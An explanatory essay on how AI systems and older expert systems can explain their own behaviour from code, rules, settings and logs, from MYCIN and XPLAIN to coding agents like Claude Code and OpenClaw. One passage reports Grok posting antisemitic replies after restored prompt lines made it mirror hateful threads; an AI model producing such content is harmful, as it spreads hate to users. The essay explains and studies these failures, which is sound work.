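# AI systems that document themselves: explanations linked to source code, and how far they can be checked

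## What would it mean for an AI system to document itself?

Self-documentation is a computer system's ability to answer questions about its own behaviour from records of its code, rules, settings and past runs. If a user asks why the system refused a request or deleted a file, the system cites a particular line of code, rule or log entry that the user can open. In the 1970s, researchers built rule-based advisers called expert systems that could show the rule behind a conclusion. Assistants built on language models are harder to document this way because much of their behaviour comes from numbers set during training, which no programmer wrote.

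An answer about such a system can rest on very different evidence. The system may look up a record, or its language model may make a statement about itself without consulting anything. The latter is a self-report, and self-reports have proved unreliable. An outsider can also inspect the code, the logs or the model without asking the system. In a chat window, an answer taken from a log file can read the same as a self-report, so it helps to know what there is to look up.

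### What the system consists of

A language model takes in text and computes a likely continuation. Its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training, determine what it computes. A model cannot open a file or send an email on its own. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, feeds it text, runs tools to carry out such actions, and enforces permissions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, uses the formula agent = model + harness.

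The two work in a cycle. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a record of what has happened so far, and sends them to the model. The model's output may contain a request for a tool, such as running a test or sending a message. The harness checks the request against its rules, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. This repeats until the task is finished or a limit stops it. In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) counts a program as a harness only if it has this loop, tools, management of the model's input and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

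Many writers use the word for everything outside the model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) includes even the choice of model and its temperature, a setting for how random the output is. That is too coarse for tracing a behaviour, since a bug in a program and a sentence in an instruction file sit in different places and need different repairs. It is easier to keep the program apart from the things it loads:

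| Part | What it contains | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Numbers set by training | Only as numbers |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions | Yes, it is prose |
| Harness | Program code for the loop, the tool calls and the permission checks | Yes, with some programming |
| Tools | Programs such as a mail client or a web search, each with a short description for the model | Yes, if the owner shares the code |
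| Retrieved documents | Files, web pages and messages that the harness copies into the model's input | Yes |
| Settings | Which model runs, how long it reasons, what it may do | Yes, usually short text files |
| Logs | Inputs, tool calls, results and errors from past runs | Yes, at some length |

The weights differ from the other parts of the system. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, contrasts them with the rules of older AI systems, which are written in the same symbols people use. Weights do not correspond directly to any human symbol. Reading the program that runs them does not help much either, because it multiplies and adds using essentially the same lines of code whether the model writes a sonnet or refuses to write one.

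A system's files can be readable and still mislead someone who reads only some of them. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, describes a personal settings file that overrides the one a team shares. If the two files name different models, a colleague who opens only the shared file will be wrong about which model the developer ran.

Unlike the other parts, logs mostly record behaviour rather than cause it. The harness writes them, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes it responsible for recording every step for logging, tracing and debugging. An execution trace is a log of one run that records the steps the program took and the values it used.

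### Which part did it?

The source of a behaviour is the part of the system that, if changed, would have changed the behaviour. Engineers can often test this counterfactual by changing one part, holding everything else fixed, and running the task again. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists replay among the things a harness may provide. Replay makes the test much easier because an engineer can start from a recorded run.

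In March and April 2026 users of Claude Code complained that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes lay behind the complaints:

- A setting. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works before it answers, from high to medium.
- A bug in the harness. An update of 26 March should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for an hour. It cleared it on every later turn as well, so the model carried on with less and less record of why it had started.
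- A line in the system prompt. From 16 April an instruction capped the text between tool calls at 25 words. Engineers later removed prompt lines to measure the effect of each, a procedure they call ablation, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models.

The company is describing its own mistakes, but its account is specific and includes dates and version numbers. The mistakes did not affect the API that other developers use to reach the models, which suggests the weights were not the cause.

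When an AI system's behaviour changes, users tend to suspect the model first. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found this habit on the forums of several coding agents. To test whether the harness could be responsible, they kept the model fixed and ran 35 consecutive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on 50 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) and tool calls. One harness and 50 tasks are a narrow basis for general claims about quality, but the experiment shows that behaviour can change substantially while the model's weights stay the same.

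Several parts can pass the test at once. Anthropic's word limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. A messier case is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which posted antisemitic replies in July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports the explanation from xAI, the company that makes Grok, that a code update had brought back a set of discarded instructions. The engineers used ablations to identify the lines that mattered, including an instruction to reply "just like a human". They found that these lines made Grok follow the tone of earlier posts in a thread, even hateful ones. Either reverting the update or deleting the lines would have prevented the behaviour. Removing other users' posts presumably would have too, in threads where those posts had set the tone. Which of these to call the source depends on what someone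 wants to fix.

The test can mislead in three ways. If a permission rule and a prompt instruction both forbid an action, removing either one alone changes nothing, so neither passes, and the engineer has to remove both to see that they mattered. A model can also give different outputs for the same input, so a single rerun proves little, and the engineer has to compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without the change. Finally, some parts pass trivially, such as the mail program, without which no email could be sent, but that doesn't help someone who asks why the system refused to send one. A useful answer names a small change that would have made the difference.

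### The spreadsheet that stayed put

Suppose an office agent has access to a company's files and mail. An employee asks it to email a payroll spreadsheet to an outside accountant, and it replies that it can't send the file. At least three mechanisms could have produced that reply.

Suppose an administrator has written a permission rule that blocks attachments to outside addresses. When the model asks to email the spreadsheet to one, the harness refuses. Claude Code uses rules of this type, and Anthropic states that the program, not the model, enforces them. The program checks rules that deny an action before rules that ask or allow, and applies the first one that matches. One of its screens lists every rule beside the settings file it comes from, which provides most of the information a link would need. An explanation of the refusal could link to the rule, the function that applied it and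 the log entry for the blocked call. However, Anthropic's later documentation says that a deny rule naming a whole tool removes that tool from the model. The log then contains no blocked call, and the evidence is the tool's absence from the list of tools that the harness sent to the model.

Suppose **a line in the system prompt** says "Do not send personal data outside the company", and the model never requests the email. An explanation could link to that line and to the logged copy of the text the model received. This establishes less than the link to the permission rule, because it shows only that the line was in the input, along with perhaps thousands of other words, and not whether it had any effect. To find out, someone has to delete the line and rerun the request several times.

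The cause may be **a learned tendency in the weights**. No rule forbids the email and no instruction mentions it, but training has left the model cautious about salary data. There is no line of code to link to as the explanation, because the same multiplication and addition code would have run if the agent had sent the file. The difference came from the joint effect of an enormous number of weights on this particular text. A link could still go to the exact version of the weights, the developer's account of the training, or test results showing how often the same model declines similar requests with an empty system prompt. These are evidence of the model's general tendency, but they don't show what happened in this run.

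In a real case of such a tendency, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins far too often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to a reward signal that had favoured it during training. The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so engineers added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* describes the published text, in which the ban on goblins, gremlins, raccoons and other creatures appears twice. An explanation can link to the ban, but there is no line to link to for the tendency that made it necessary, and the people who ran the training had to find its cause.

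### Asking, pointing and checking

Researchers had defined much of this before language-model agents existed. In *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, Bohlender and Köhl (2019) define a representation *E* of information as an explanation of *X* for a target group *G* if and only if processing *E* makes any representative member of *G* understand *X*. A system *S* is explainable by a means *M*, with respect to *X* and *G*, if and only if *M* can produce such an *E*. The means might be a human expert or a separate program. If the system is itself the means (*M* = *S*), it is self-explainable.

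In the office example, *X* is the refusal, *G* is the staff and *M* is the agent. Under the definition, whether a system is explainable depends on all three. The same agent might explain its permission rules well to an administrator but fail to make them clear to the employee.

Bohlender and Köhl also distinguish faithful explanations from made-up stories. A faithful explanation carries real information about the thing it explains, so it must come from a reliable source, which they say "presumably" needs some kind of deep access to the system's internals. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) are less strict in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, a review of 105 studies. They hold that an explainer can sometimes use the system's current state without examining its internals. That seems right for a ferry that changes course because another boat is in the way, but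 it fails for the spreadsheet. The permission rule, the prompt line and the learned tendency would all produce the same polite sentence, so an explainer that sees only the conversation has to guess which one was responsible. With access to the rules and logs, it could identify the permission check, but if it had access to the weights, it would still have to interpret the numbers.

Neither definition requires that the reader be able to verify anything. An explanation could be true and well understood while the reader takes it entirely on trust. For self-documentation it is worth separating three demands:

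- Someone can ask the system about its behaviour. Almost any chatbot meets this one, since it will produce some answer.
- The answer points to a record. An agent that cites "company policy" fails here; one that cites a numbered rule in a named file passes.
- The reader can check the record, which means opening it, seeing that it matches the answer and establishing that it was in force during the run.

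An explanation is grounded if it points to a specific version of a file, rule or trace entry that the reader can open. The file shown may still differ from the one that ran. Attestation, a signed statement (usually by hardware) of which software a machine has loaded, can partly address this problem. Molina leaves it to the developer, who knows the internal processes, to judge how faithful an explanation is. The demand for checkable records is an attempt to let everyone else do some of that judging.

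Beyer and colleagues instead rank systems by their initiative in explaining themselves and by how well the explanations fit their audience. Their scale runs from level 0, no explanation, to level 5, where a system can explain all its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant audience. A system that explains only on request reaches level 1 at best, because level 2 requires it to notice by itself that something needs explaining. No working system in the review got past level 2. A system could score well on this scale without ever showing anyone a record, while an agent that waits for a question and then links to the right rule would score poorly but be more useful to someone who wants to check its explanation.

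### What it does and what it did

Documentation of an AI system can cover its general behaviour or a single run. If a user asks why an agent didn't send a spreadsheet, the general documentation gives the policy that the agent does not send payroll files to outside addresses, while the trace of that run shows that the model requested an email at 14:02 and rule 7 blocked it. Beyer and colleagues draw a similar line between explanations of models, which set out capabilities and limits, and explanations of behaviour, which give the relevant features, at least one reason and the steps that led to the outcome. They reserve "self-explainability" for explanations of behaviour that the system generates at runtime, which for them includes analysis after the event.

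Bohlender and Köhl's running example is a car navigation system that leaves the freeway and rejoins it at the next opportunity. The manual describes what the system can do, but engineers wrote it before the car was on the road, so it can't include the traffic message about an accident that the system has just received. The message log records that message, but in a form that suits engineers and confuses most drivers. A small accident symbol on the map would probably satisfy the driver. Beyer and colleagues likewise don't classify systems that only keep logs as self-explainable, because someone still has to turn the log into an explanation.

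Documentation can be accurate but irrelevant to the case at hand. The office agent may well have a rule about payroll files, but the email could have failed because the mail server was down. The trace would show which was the cause, though the employee couldn't learn from it whether to expect the same result tomorrow. Documentation for agents also goes stale quickly. The five coding agents that Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and in their example session with Qwen Code an update installed automatically. An employee who asks on Friday about Tuesday's refusal may be talking to a different version of the harness, with different rules, so the answer has to name the version that was running on Tuesday.

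## How can a program explain itself from its own rules and code?

Expert systems are the easiest case for self-documentation because their advice came from rules and procedures in files that a programmer could open, rather than from weights. The program could also record each step as it ran. The best of these systems could trace a conclusion back through their rules to the answers a user had typed in. Users also wanted to know why they should believe the rules, which was much harder to answer from the program's own files.

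### Rules that MYCIN could run and print

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and which drugs to treat them with. It worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it tried rules that could establish the organism's identity. If a rule depended on a fact MYCIN didn't have, finding that fact became a new goal, and MYCIN tried more rules or asked the doctor.

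MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command called RULE that displayed the rule behind the program's current question in LISP, the project's programming language. The researchers agreed that an English version would partly justify the question to a doctor, so they wrote a translator. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY and added a companion, HOW.

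The translator was feasible because the rules were made from a small set of parts. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes a library of 60 primitives from which rule writers built every rule. One primitive, CONCLUDE, appears in a rule for recognising the bacterium Neisseria as `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`. For each primitive, MYCIN stored a template that gave the meaning of each position. For CONCLUDE, these are the object in question, the attribute, its value, the certainty of the rule's conditions, and how strongly the conclusion would follow if those conditions definitely held. By filling in the template with English names, the program could print that there was strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism was Neisseria.

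The templates also let MYCIN search its rules. To list every rule that could identify Neisseria, a routine took the rules that conclude an identity and kept those with NEISSERIA in the value position. Authors didn't have to document new rules that used the standard primitives. The English came from the same rule that the program executed, so updating the rule also updated the English.

MYCIN recorded each consultation in a history tree. Each node held a goal and showed whether the program pursued it by asking a question or by trying rules. For each rule tried, the node recorded whether it succeeded and, if not, why. When a rule needed a missing fact, the goal of finding that fact became a branch below the rule. The tree was an execution trace arranged by purpose, so the reason for any step was one level above it.

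### A question about a hospital infection

Scott and colleagues print a consultation that shows the tree in use. MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient acquired the infection with ORGANISM-1 in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN restates the question in full to show how it has interpreted the command, then displays that it is using RULE037 to determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism stains gram-negative in a standard laboratory test, is rod-shaped, and is facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). It lists these conditions separately from the one still open, which is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. If the patient did not, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

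The doctor types WHY again, and the program moves up a level of the tree. It needs the category to apply RULE003, which identifies the organism by comparing it with the members of its category and has a strength of 0.9.

The HOW command goes down the tree instead. MYCIN numbers the lines of its answers, so the doctor can enter HOW 1.3 to ask how it established that the organism is facultative. MYCIN cites RULE027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. If the doctor enters HOW 1.1, which is about the gram stain, MYCIN prints "You said so" and refers to question 11.

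A doctor who had mistyped the stain would find the mistake there. Each step in these answers cited a numbered rule or question, and the doctor could print any rule by its number. But the doctor had to trust that the printed rule was the one that had run.

After a consultation the doctor could also type questions in ordinary English. MYCIN processed them crudely, using a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 patterns to work out the type of question, then passing it to a routine for that type, which the researchers called a specialist. The specialists could still handle questions about things that hadn't happened. When a doctor asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, the specialist found the one rule that could have concluded it, RULE033. The rule required a round organism and this one was a rod, so MYCIN had never tried it. When asked why it hadn't used RULE112, MYCIN printed the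 chain of goals that led to the rule and showed that the rule needed the organism's identity to find the organism's identity. If a doctor asked why MYCIN didn't think the organism was E. coli when it had in fact concluded that it was, the specialist ignored the false premise and explained how MYCIN had reached its conclusion.

### The code that MYCIN did not read

MYCIN's explanation routines read the rules but not the code of the rule interpreter, the program that decides which rules to try and when. Scott and colleagues considered having the routines read the interpreter, or a stored description of it, but instead wrote their own knowledge of it into the routines. The routine that looks for rules about Neisseria, for instance, relies on the fact that the interpreter keeps a list of the rules that can settle each attribute. If a programmer had changed how the interpreter handled circular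 rules without updating the relevant routine, the doctor would have received a clear but wrong account of why RULE112 didn't run. MYCIN's explanations of a rule came from the rule itself, but its explanations of the order of events rested partly on its programmers' description of the interpreter.

The same limit applied to anything the team had written as ordinary LISP. The explanation routines could not explain the procedure that chose a therapy, so William Clancey took on the job of moving it into rules. Some of the dosing calculations were too mathematical for rules, so the team left them in special-purpose functions and adapted that code separately to produce explanations. A programmer could easily read all of this LISP, but the program could not turn it into English, because an explanation routine can handle only the forms its builders planned for.

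### What a rule leaves out

Clancey later tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules with a tutoring program called GUIDON. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) reports his surprise at how little the explanations could do for a student. For example, one rule states that patients under 8 should not get tetracycline, an antibiotic. MYCIN could display the rule and show where it had used it, but it could not explain that the drug settles in growing bones and blackens permanent teeth, because nobody had put that in. Without this reason, which an experienced doctor already knows, a student has nothing to remember the rule by. The reason also helps a doctor judge when to break the rule, since discoloured teeth might well be acceptable if no other drug would cure a dangerous infection.

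Some of what MYCIN did print was misleading. One of its rules applies to patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. In English the age limit looks like a medical criterion, but it was there to screen out children, whom the rule's writers assumed not to be alcoholics. MYCIN also explained its certainty figures incompletely. In rules about causes, a figure such as 0.8 could combine how strongly the evidence pointed to a disease with how important it was to consider that disease when choosing treatment, but MYCIN's English for the figure mentioned only the evidence.

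Clancey's criticism applies most strongly to the order of rules and conditions. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order people had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, that was because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543. The order of conditions inside a rule, however, often did reflect an expert's strategy, such as establishing that the patient had meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial. The program did not record whether an ordering was deliberate.

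Clancey's partial remedy was a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. An organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies there and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, the program explained that organisms from the mouth and throat can get into an alcoholic's lungs, and that alcoholics are more susceptible to infection. Clancey did not want these causal explanations to replace the rules, because doctors mostly go straight from signs to likely diagnoses and can't observe many of the steps in between.

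When Clancey's group asked doctors to justify rules they followed, the doctors very often couldn't, or they gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that these clearly weren't the steps they had used. Medical students had long learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helps them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research has discredited this explanation, but it still works as a memory aid. A false justification can therefore satisfy readers and lead them to use a rule correctly. Even when a system gives plausible reasons for its answers, readers need to know where those reasons came from.

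### How XPLAIN kept the reasons

At MIT, William Swartout found the same gap in the Digitalis Advisor, a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but the toxic dose is not far above the useful one. The program lowered the dose for patients with conditions that made them more sensitive to the drug, such as high blood calcium.

In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, and he answered them himself. One asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program could not have given that answer. He did not formally analyze these informal trials, but they convinced him that users ask for justifications as well as descriptions.

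*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) examines the two usual ways to make a program explain itself. In one, which Swartout calls canned text, a programmer writes an English explanation for each part of the program, and it appears when that part runs. Canned text is easy to write for a small program, but the programmer has to anticipate every question. A programmer can also change the code without updating the text, so that the explanation no longer matches what the program does. Comments in source code carry the same risk today.

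The alternative is to translate the code itself, as the Digitalis Advisor did. When a user asked how it checked for calcium, it printed that if the calcium level was above 10, or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added hypercalcemia (high blood calcium) to a list of reasons. This text can't disagree with the code, but it can still be a poor explanation. It keeps the variable names unchanged, so its quality depends on how well the programmers chose them. It also mixes bookkeeping steps with medical ones and never states outright that the dose will go down.

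It also gives no reason why calcium matters. High calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous heart rhythm. Whoever wrote the calcium check relied on this fact, but the program doesn't need it to run the check. Swartout compares the program to someone who bakes a good cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

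His solution was to have another program write the Digitalis Advisor and keep a record of how it did so. The system is called XPLAIN, and the longer paper *XPLAIN* (1983) gives the details. Its automatic programmer, the Writer, draws on two bodies of knowledge. The domain model contains facts about causes, such as the effect of calcium on the heart. The domain principles contain general methods for treating patients. The Writer produces the calcium check as follows:

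1. It starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks this into narrower goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity.
2. It finds a domain principle for that goal. If a patient has a finding that causes the same danger as too much of the drug, the principle is to reduce the dose, and otherwise to maintain it.
3. It searches the domain model for findings that fit the pattern. High calcium and low potassium both match, because each can lead to ventricular fibrillation by the same route as digitalis.
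4. It writes a separate check for each finding. The general words "finding" and "drug" become "increased serum calcium" and "digitalis".
5. It breaks these checks down further, until every step is a basic operation such as a multiplication.

The record of these steps is a tree called the refinement structure, with the general goal at the top and the finished program along the bottom. When a user asks why the program needs the potassium level, XPLAIN finds the current step in the tree and searches upward from there. It prints the goal (anticipating digitalis toxicity), then the causal facts that matched the principle, then the action that follows. If the user then asks why it needs the calcium level, XPLAIN prints a shorter explanation that includes the analogy with potassium.

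XPLAIN can explain single runs too, because the finished program leaves an execution trace. In one example, the patient's calcium is 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program reduces the dose. It multiplies the previous dose, 0.25, by the reduction constant for high calcium, 0.8, to get a new dose of 0.20. Labels on the steps in the Writer's methods separate bookkeeping from medicine, so an explanation for a doctor can leave out the bookkeeping.

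Unlike a human programmer's recollection of why a line is there, these justifications are guaranteed to cite the fact that caused the code to be included. XPLAIN justifies the calcium check by citing the link between calcium and fibrillation in the domain model, which is also what caused the Writer to include the check. Removing that link and running the Writer again makes the check disappear, so the cited reason passes the counterfactual test for the source of a behaviour.

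Writing the principles down also exposed an error. The old advisor assumed that myxedema, a disease caused by low thyroid function, made patients more sensitive to digitalis, so it lowered the dose by a factor of 0.67. But the principle for anticipating toxicity requires that a finding's effect at least add to the drug's, and myxedema did not fit. Swartout returned to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, causing the drug to build up, so it belonged in a different part of the calculation. The old program could print an accurate trace of each step in its myxedema check, but the trace would not have shown that the check was medically wrong.

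XPLAIN's explanations go back only as far as the domain model, whose causal facts the system takes as given. If someone had entered a false fact, the program would have contained a bad check with a justification that looked sound. XPLAIN also couldn't explain the constraint that caught the myxedema error, although Swartout concedes that the constraint has medical content. It reproduced major portions of the old advisor but still lacked the routines for judging whether the treatment was working and the model of how the body removes the drug.

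An obvious objection is the effort of writing down the knowledge behind a program before the program exists. Swartout had planned to build the records by hand because he feared that automatic programming would be too hard. He came to think that once the knowledge was in a form good enough for explanation, generating the code took little more work. For parts written by hand, XPLAIN falls back on translating the code. He also considered the opposite approach, a system that would analyse finished code to recover the reasons behind it. He argued that it would need the same medical knowledge and would face ambiguity, because it would have to infer the principles from the code. That seems right, and it applies to people as well. Someone reading a permission rule that blocks attachments to outside addresses can see what it blocks, but can only guess whether the administrator was thinking of privacy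 law or of last year's leak.

Researchers also worked on self-explaining programs outside medicine. *Self-Revealing Software* (Paul, 1987), published by the RAND Corporation, presents REVEAL, a method for building software that can explain its knowledge and reasoning. Paul developed it along with SAL, an expert system for asbestos litigation, and intends it for complex, unstructured fields and for programs with general control structures.

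### Agents with goals in their code

The code of some programs contains part of the reasons for their actions. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, the programmer specifies goals, the plans that can achieve each goal and the conditions under which each plan applies. The agent then chooses among the plans as its beliefs about the world change. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to get coffee. The kitchen has free coffee of low quality and requires a staff card. A colleague, Ann, has better coffee in her office, but it is available only if she is there. A shop sells good coffee at a high price. In one run, Ann is out, and the agent picks up its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there.

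To explain why the agent picked up its own card, an algorithm starts at that action and works up the tree of goals and plans. It collects the goals that the action served, the conditions that made it possible or excluded alternatives, and the preferences between options that were open. For this action it finds six factors:

- The agent wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
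- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Winikoff's algorithm shortens these explanations by using the alternative that people usually have in mind when they ask such questions. If the question is why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the algorithm removes the goals and conditions that both actions share, which leaves only that the agent had its own card and preferred it. If the user names no alternative, the algorithm computes an explanation against each valid alternative and returns the union of the results. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the contrastive explanations were significantly shorter.

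Like MYCIN's answers, these explanations come from the structure that produced the behaviour. But the basic version of Winikoff's algorithm reports that the agent "preferred" one option whenever it took that option while another was open. Saying that the agent preferred kitchen coffee therefore adds nothing to the fact that it went to the kitchen. A programmer can make the explanation more precise by adding information about what each option is worth, but someone has to supply that information, just as someone had to supply XPLAIN's medical facts.

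Winikoff also tested the explanations on people, and found some evidence that they preferred contrastive answers and that these answers increased their trust, their sense of understanding and their confidence that the system was correct. Surprisingly, explanations in general brought no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. In the MYCIN group's survey of 200 physicians, by contrast, good explanations came out as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. The studies are decades apart and concern different systems, so they don't contradict each other, but people may well want explanations more than they benefit from them. Trust is also a questionable measure of success, because a good explanation should lower trust when the system has made a mistake.

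### Descriptions learned from traces

All of these methods need rules, principles or plans that the explanation routines can read, which many robot controllers lack. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) treat an explanation as a function that takes a question and a robot's control logic and returns an answer. Their system infers the control logic from the code as it runs. Programmers annotate the functions that count as actions and the variables that describe the robot's situation. As the robot works, the annotations record which action it took in which situation, and the system builds a statistical model of the robot's behaviour from these records.

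The programmers also supply a set of true-or-false tests, such as whether the robot is holding a part, with an English phrase for each. The system uses these to answer three kinds of question: when the robot does something, what it does in a given situation, and why it didn't do something. To answer a "when" question, it collects the situations in which the model contains the action. It then looks for a short combination of tests that is true in those situations and false in the others, and prints the matching phrases. To answer a "why didn't you" question, it compares the current situation with those in which the robot normally takes the action and reports the difference.

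Hayes and Shah demonstrated the method on hand-written conditional logic and on controllers that had learned by trial and error, including neural networks. This range is its main advantage, because a neural network has no rule to translate. However, the answers describe the learned model rather than the code, so they can be wrong about the code. A branch that never ran while the system was recording is missing from the model. The answers can also present a coincidence as a condition. For example, a robot's code might make it inspect a part whenever a sensor fires. If a warning light happened to be on during every recorded inspection, and at no other time, the system might answer that the robot inspects parts when the light is on. Someone who checked the code would find no mention of the light. MYCIN couldn't make this kind of mistake about a rule, because it printed the rule itself.

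### A language model that reads a design model

Language models removed one of the old obstacles, the need to anticipate how people will phrase their questions. Sushri, Dass and colleagues at Georgia Tech (2024), in *Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents*, added a module called Ask-TMK to VERA, a program in which students build and simulate models of ecosystems. Ask-TMK combines a language model with an explicit description of VERA's design, called a task, method and knowledge (TMK) model. The tasks are VERA's goals, each with its inputs and outputs. The methods describe how VERA accomplishes a task, as a series of states and the transitions between them. The knowledge part defines the concepts that the tasks and methods use. VERA's core developers wrote the TMK model by hand from the software documentation.

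When a student asks a question, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, first sorts it into one of three classes. For questions about how VERA does something, Ask-TMK loads the tasks and methods. For most others it loads everything, and the third class is for questions it can't answer. A search program then picks the four entries in the design model most similar to the question. The language model writes an answer from these entries and refines it. It is instructed to say it doesn't know if the files don't contain the information.

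The paper's worked example is a question about how best to use VERA's output. The four retrieved entries have similarity scores between 63% and 65%. The top one describes Ask-TMK itself, which has little to do with the question. The final answer is sensible but generic: analyse the simulation results, change the parameters and explore "what if" scenarios.

Sushri and colleagues tested Ask-TMK on 66 questions, most of them adapted from published question banks. They rated each answer high, medium or low for including the relevant information, keeping to the question and being correct. Every rating was high except one medium for keeping to the question. These results are weak evidence of the system's quality because its developer gave the ratings and a second researcher reviewed only some of the initial ones. No students took part. Sushri and colleagues acknowledge that the developers' familiarity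 with the system may have biased both the questions and the ratings, and they plan user studies. Only one of the 66 questions was in the "why not" category, which MYCIN's specialists had handled in several forms.

Ask-TMK's explanations are also less directly tied to the running code than MYCIN's were. The developers wrote the design model separately, so they can change VERA and forget to update the model. Swartout raised the same objection to canned text. The language model then rewords what it retrieves and may add errors. A high correctness rating shows that an answer matches the code only if the rater compared the two.

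One test question asks why a simulation gave a particular output. All nine questions in its category received top marks on every measure. Yet the pipeline that Sushri and colleagues describe gives the language model the question and parts of the design model but no record of the student's simulation, so it can't establish why the rabbits died out in that particular run.

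## How do today's assistants and agents look up their own workings?

Most agents can read files and web pages because their ordinary work requires it. A developer can let an agent use the same tools to look up its own workings by telling it where to find its documentation and code. Unlike Ask-TMK, such an agent needs no separate design model. But the agent has to choose the right file, read it correctly and report its contents accurately, and the file has to match the version that is running.

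### OpenClaw's directions to its own source

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw* that he made the agent "very aware" of what its source code is, how it runs in its harness, where its documentation is and which model it uses.

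Much of this awareness comes from text that the harness supplies. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt* documentation page, the harness assembles a new prompt for every run. One line of the prompt lists the host computer, the operating system, the model and the reasoning level. If a user asks which model is running, the model can copy the answer from that line.

Another part of the prompt gives the locations of the documentation and the source code. If the user installed OpenClaw by copying its code repository, both are in folders on the same computer. If the user installed a package, the documentation comes with it, and the prompt gives an address for the source on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model has instructions to consult the documentation first for questions about OpenClaw's behaviour, commands, settings or architecture. In package installs, it should turn to the source when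 the documentation is incomplete or out of date.

Suppose a user keeps long-term notes in a file called MEMORY.md, which OpenClaw copies into the model's input on every turn. The user asks why the agent keeps missing some of the notes. A good answer would take these steps:

1. For questions about settings, the prompt directs the model to an action called `config.schema.lookup`, which returns the description of a setting and the limits on its value.
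2. The model looks up `agents.defaults.bootstrapMaxChars`, the maximum number of characters that OpenClaw copies from any one such file. The default is 12,000.
3. If it needs more background, it opens `docs/gateway/configuration.md` and `docs/gateway/configuration-reference.md`.
4. It checks the user's own configuration, because the description of a setting doesn't establish what value this installation uses.
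5. The command `/context list` shows how long the file is on disk and how much of it reached the model.
6. The model answers that the file has 15,000 characters, that OpenClaw shortened it to 12,000, and that the missing notes are still on disk.

The user can check each part of this answer by opening the configuration and the file. Raising the limit and asking again would test whether the limit caused the behaviour. The second step is the weak point because the prompt specifies where to look up settings, but the model has to infer which setting matters.

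Steinberger debugs OpenClaw in much the same way. He asks the agent which tools it sees and what error it gets, then tells it to read the source code and find the problem. He clearly finds this useful, but he gives no figures for how often the agent's diagnosis is right.

### Claude Code and the map of its documentation

In a blog post, *claude_code_docs_map.md*, Willison (2025) records Claude Code looking up its own documentation. He had asked about a hook that hadn't triggered. A hook is a command that the user sets to run automatically at a certain point, such as before Claude Code uses a tool. Claude Code fetched a map of its documentation, then a guide to hooks, then the full reference page on hooks. It replied that the script in his settings file checked a variable called `$PROMPT`, whereas the documentation calls for a "PreToolUse" hook that reads the details of the tool call from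 its input.

Willison doesn't report whether the correction worked, but he could check one part of the diagnosis against his settings file and the other against a public page.

He also intercepted the system prompt to find out why Claude Code did this, and found an instruction to fetch the documentation whenever the user asks what Claude Code can do, asks a question such as "are you able...", or wants to know how to use a feature. The lookup therefore depends on the model recognising such questions and following the instruction.

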